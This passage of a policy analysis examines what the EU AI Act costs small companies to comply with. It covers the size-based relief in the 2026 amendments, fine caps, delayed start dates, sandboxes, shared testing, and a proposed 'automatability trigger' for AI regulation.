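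The Center for Data Innovation told small businesses to expect costs of "up to €400,000" for one high-risk product, according to Tech Monitor. Tech Monitor says the center defines a small business as one with up to 50 employees or 10 million euros in turnover. CEPS objected that the study the center drew on gave different numbers, and that the center had probably added two of them together. But the study does give that total, for a company with 100 employees. The center wrongly applied it to companies half that size, for which the study's upper estimate was 319,000 euros.

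Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, applied the figure to an average small or medium-sized company. Voss (2022) assumed a turnover of 10 million euros and a 10 percent profit margin, so that the cost would cut profits by 40 percent. That would be true only in the first year, and only for a company that has no quality system and pays the highest estimate. In later years the 71,400 euros would take about 7 percent of profits. An average company also has no high-risk AI to certify, since the Center for Data Innovation itself put the share of European non-financial businesses using any AI at about 7 percent.

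According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission's staff left quality systems out of the official impact assessment because they assumed most companies that make AI already have them. Renda and colleagues thought small companies were less likely to have them. A survey of how many small makers of high-risk AI already run a quality system could settle much of the dispute.

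### Surveys and missing costs

Industry surveys haven't settled the question. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade body, tested the draft law with young companies for *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), but only nine took part, and it warned that the results were not representative. The consulting firm Intellera (2022) estimated the costs for small companies by building on the 2021 study, so its work doesn't independently confirm that study.

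Surveys on the cost of preparing for the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, have produced very different answers. Renda and colleagues cite one in which nine out of ten small and medium-sized firms in Dublin had spent 5,000 euros. In another, by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74 percent of such firms had spent more than 100,000 dollars.

Compliance cost is also only part of a law's effect on a market. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the 2021 study didn't count higher prices for customers, uncertainty, or gains in public trust. Some companies may also leave the market. A working paper cited in O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that the GDPR drove about a third of apps off the Google Play store. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said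 they might avoid making high-risk AI.

### Lighter duties for smaller companies

The original Act gave most of its relief to small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees. The 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended much of that relief to "small mid-caps", which have up to 749 employees. The table sorts the main measures by type.

| Measure | Who gets it | Type |
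|---|---|---|
| Shorter form for technical documentation | Small and medium-sized companies; small mid-caps since July 2026 | Tiered obligation |
| Quality system in proportion to size | All providers, especially smaller ones | Tiered obligation |
| Simplified version of parts of the quality system | Microenterprises at first; now all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked firms | Tiered obligation |
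| Lower maximum fine for most violations | Small and medium-sized companies; small mid-caps since July 2026 | Tiered penalty |
| Supervised testing before launch (sandboxes) | Companies that a national authority or the AI Office accepts | Compliance subsidy |
| Guidance, templates and a service desk | Everyone, with particular attention to smaller companies | Compliance subsidy |
| Later start for high-risk duties | All providers | Postponement |
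| No duties for systems already on the market | All providers, until they significantly change the design | Exemption |

None of the size-based measures removes a duty. A small company still needs documentation and a quality system, and the regulation requires the same "degree of rigour" from everyone. The simpler section 404 audits similarly cut the cost of a check without abolishing it.

The short documentation form will probably save less than its prominence suggests. Documents and records make up 15 percent of the 29,277 euros per system in the 2021 study, so a form that halved this work would save about 2,200 euros. A lighter quality system could save a small company far more, because the quality system accounts for most of the cost of complying. The amount depends on guidelines that the Commission must write.

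Lawmakers extended the relief partly so that companies wouldn't face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrew the small-company definition. Experience with British VAT suggests that this will move the incentive to stay small from 250 employees to 750. But the simplified quality system still stops at the lower limit, so a company now loses the relief in two steps, each of which gives it less reason to stop growing than losing all the relief at once would.

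Representatives of small developers welcomed the changes. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the changes address several of its members' concerns but leave gaps.

### A cap on fines that leaves out model developers

For most violations of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two. A small company with a turnover of 1 million euros therefore risks at most 30,000 euros instead of 15 million.

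This protects the company from ruin, but it weakens the reason to comply. A ten-person company without a quality system would pay at least 177,000 euros to comply in the first year, by the 2021 study's figures. Breaking the rule would cost less, even if a regulator were certain to catch the company and impose the maximum fine. The stronger deterrent is the authorities' power to order a system off the market, since a company with one product could lose all its income.

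The lower cap doesn't apply to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission fines them under a separate provision, and the European Commission's *Article 101* page shows its text after the 2026 changes. The new regulation amended the article on other fines but not this one, so the maximum for model providers is still the higher figure. The ten-person model developer in the Hugging Face section would risk a fine of up to 15 million euros on a turnover of 1 million, 500 times the maximum for a hiring-software company of the same size.

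These are maximums, and the Commission can choose a much smaller fine. Still, the gap is odd, because people arguing for relief most often mention small open-weight developers. The EU would lose little by extending the lower cap to small model providers, since a company could not pay a fine of fifteen times its turnover anyway.

### More time, and a reason to launch early

The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the new regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

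The regulation cites governments' late preparation as the reason, rather than small companies' lack of money. The technical standards for complying with the Act weren't ready, and neither were many national authorities. A company that tried to comply in 2026 would have had to guess what regulators wanted and perhaps redo the work later. Regulators therefore cause some of the cost of complying with a new rule, and governments can reduce it by finishing their own work before the rule takes effect.

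But the delay rewarded companies that had waited. Those that had already hired staff and built a quality system gained little and have less reason to prepare early next time. The SEC's repeated postponements for small listed companies had a similar drawback.

The Act also exempts systems already on the market before the start date. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting requirements that apply to a rival launching in January 2028.

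Companies of any size can use this exemption, and it favors those already in business, as the American exemption for small refineries does. It also discourages improvement, because a developer that discovers a bias in its hiring tool may hesitate to redesign it if the new version would have to meet the full set of duties. If many companies hurry to launch in the autumn of 2027, they would be bunching by launch date instead of by size.

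### Sandboxes and the service desk

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before launching it. The company and regulator agree on a plan, which may include tests with real users. This could help a company that doesn't understand the rules, because it can ask the regulator directly and correct mistakes before they become violations.

The 2026 regulation gave national governments an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one sandbox running. That is four months before the high-risk duties start for hiring and credit software, so a company that waits for a late sandbox will have little time to learn from it. The Commission also has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on overlaps with existing product laws, and until 2 September to publish a template for monitoring systems after launch.

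The AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, but it covers mainly systems whose makers also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. A start-up that builds its hiring tool on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox instead, so few smaller companies will benefit from the priority.

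The Commission's service desk takes up less of companies' time. It answers questions and publishes the text of the Act with the 2026 changes marked, so small developers don't have to combine two laws themselves. This helps with not knowing the rules, which is the most likely problem among the small developers on Hugging Face who have duties under the Act.

Nobody can yet measure whether sandboxes make companies more likely to meet the high-risk duties, because the duties haven't started. As with free advice for small polluters, a fair test would need random selection. A national authority with more applicants than places could admit companies by lottery, then compare compliance between those admitted and those turned away after December 2027.

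### Templates and shared tests

Some ways of cutting costs would help developers of every size. A platform such as Hugging Face could build official forms into the page where developers upload a model. The platform could read the number of parameters from the files, estimate training compute once the developer enters the number of tokens, and insert the full licence text, which even large companies on Hugging Face often leave out.

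Templates help only where paperwork is the obstacle to compliance. Paperwork was the obstacle for Finland's small firms, but apparently not for the Seoul signatories that had no safety framework.

Renda and colleagues assumed that testing a system for certification would cost about 10,000 euros, but experts at their workshop thought this was too low because no common procedures existed. Participants suggested letting small companies share quality systems, testing and legal advice, and some pointed to Singapore, which subsidizes tests for such companies.

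Suppose a good test of whether hiring software discriminates costs 300,000 euros to develop. If 100 companies split the cost, each pays 3,000 euros, and a public agency could make the test free by paying the whole sum. Each company would still have to run the test on its own system, interpret the results and fix any problems. Some questions would also have to stay secret, because a company could train its software to pass the public ones. The agency could publish the method and practice questions and keep a second set for official checks.

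### Public computing

California's SB 53 pairs its safety rules with a plan for cheaper computing. It set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Building the cluster depends on lawmakers funding it.

Cheap computing would do little to lower compliance costs for makers of hiring or credit software. The 2021 study's estimate consists almost entirely of staff time, testing services and data, and includes nothing for computing. Cheap computing would help more with safety tests of large models, though the specialists who design and supervise the tests would remain expensive.

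A public cluster might create more developers who need help with compliance, since some would use it to train models large enough to fall under the law. In response, the state could give priority to developers who publish their test results. Free computing would then raise the benefit of complying, B in the decision rule, as well as reduce the cost.

### Duties that wait for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, propose another form of relief, an "automatability trigger", under which a law would take effect only once AI systems can do much of the compliance work cheaply. They expect AI systems to become able to run tests, compile reports, follow changes in the law and write to regulators at low cost.

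1. The legislature passes a duty without a start date and describes the automated tool that will bring it into force.
2. Companies or researchers build tools that might meet the description.
3. An official decides that one of them does.
4. The duty begins shortly afterward, perhaps a month later.

Their example is a law against exporting the parameters of dangerous models without permission. It covers models that used more than $10 million of computing in training and would substantially help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. "Substantially" means raising the person's chance of success by 50 percent, or halving the cost, compared with using the internet alone.

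The law would take effect once the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify which models the law covers. The tool could wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. It would have to be available to every affected company on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that people can check. O'Keefe and Frazier say these numbers are illustrative and that lawmakers could change them.

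A revenue threshold such as California's exempts small developers from the cost of compliance, while a trigger is meant to keep that cost low for everyone. A 10,000-dollar check would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a 10-million-dollar training run. With a trigger, small developers would have no exemption to lose by growing, and a start-up's dangerous model would get the same check as Google's.

The trigger could also make regulation come too late. If AI can help people make pathogens before it can detect models with that ability, the law won't yet be in force when the danger arrives. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and say the choice depends on whether lawmakers worry more about regulating too early or too late. Setting a date after which the duty applies even without a tool would limit the delay.

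Businesses may also have too little reason to build the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the trigger would signal a future market, but no developer has to buy a tool until it exists and the official approves it. The companies best able to build one are probably the leading AI developers, which would have to obey the law once their tool brought it into force. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidizing computing and promising in advance to buy successful tools. Those promises would be a stronger incentive than the signal, because they would guarantee a builder revenue even if AI developers would rather the tool didn't exist.

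Some duties will stay expensive no matter how good AI becomes, because AI tools can't guard a data center or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before release. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of these costs to remain than the law professor Paul Ohm does. Ohm thinks most regulations will soon impose no compliance burden.

### Who checks the automated checker

Dangerous models are rare, so even with a 1 percent error rate, many of the tool's flags would be wrong. If 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the tool would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 10 harmless ones. About half of the flagged developers would be innocent, so people would still have to investigate each case, and that costs far more than 10,000 dollars.

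Establishing the error rate is harder. To be 95 percent sure that a tool misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, the official would have to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. There may not be 300 such models, and deliberately making them would be dangerous. Someone would also have to confirm by other means that each one helps people engineer a pathogen. Doing this with human uplift studies, at the 200,000 euros each assumed earlier, would cost 60 million euros. Without this evidence, the official would rely on judgment, and the history of EPA's refinery exemptions suggests that such judgments can change with each administration.

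A developer could also cheat by manipulating an approved tool or giving it incomplete information. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using such a tool properly might face fewer inspections or get a presumption in court that they had complied. They would deny this protection to companies that cheat, but a regulator has to detect the cheating first, and fewer inspections make that less likely. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use the tool to train a model toward the ability the tool detects.

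The regulator could adopt Gujarat's remedy by assigning tools at random, paying the vendors from a common fund and having human experts repeat a sample of the tests. The repeated tests would add to the cost, but they would detect when a tool had become less accurate as models changed, which a single initial approval would not.

Automation removes only the administrative cost of compliance. Current AI models can probably draft a training-data summary in minutes, but a company may still be unwilling to name its crawlers. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's AI system could answer questions about a company's plans without any official reading the confidential details. This might make companies more candid with regulators, though not with the public.
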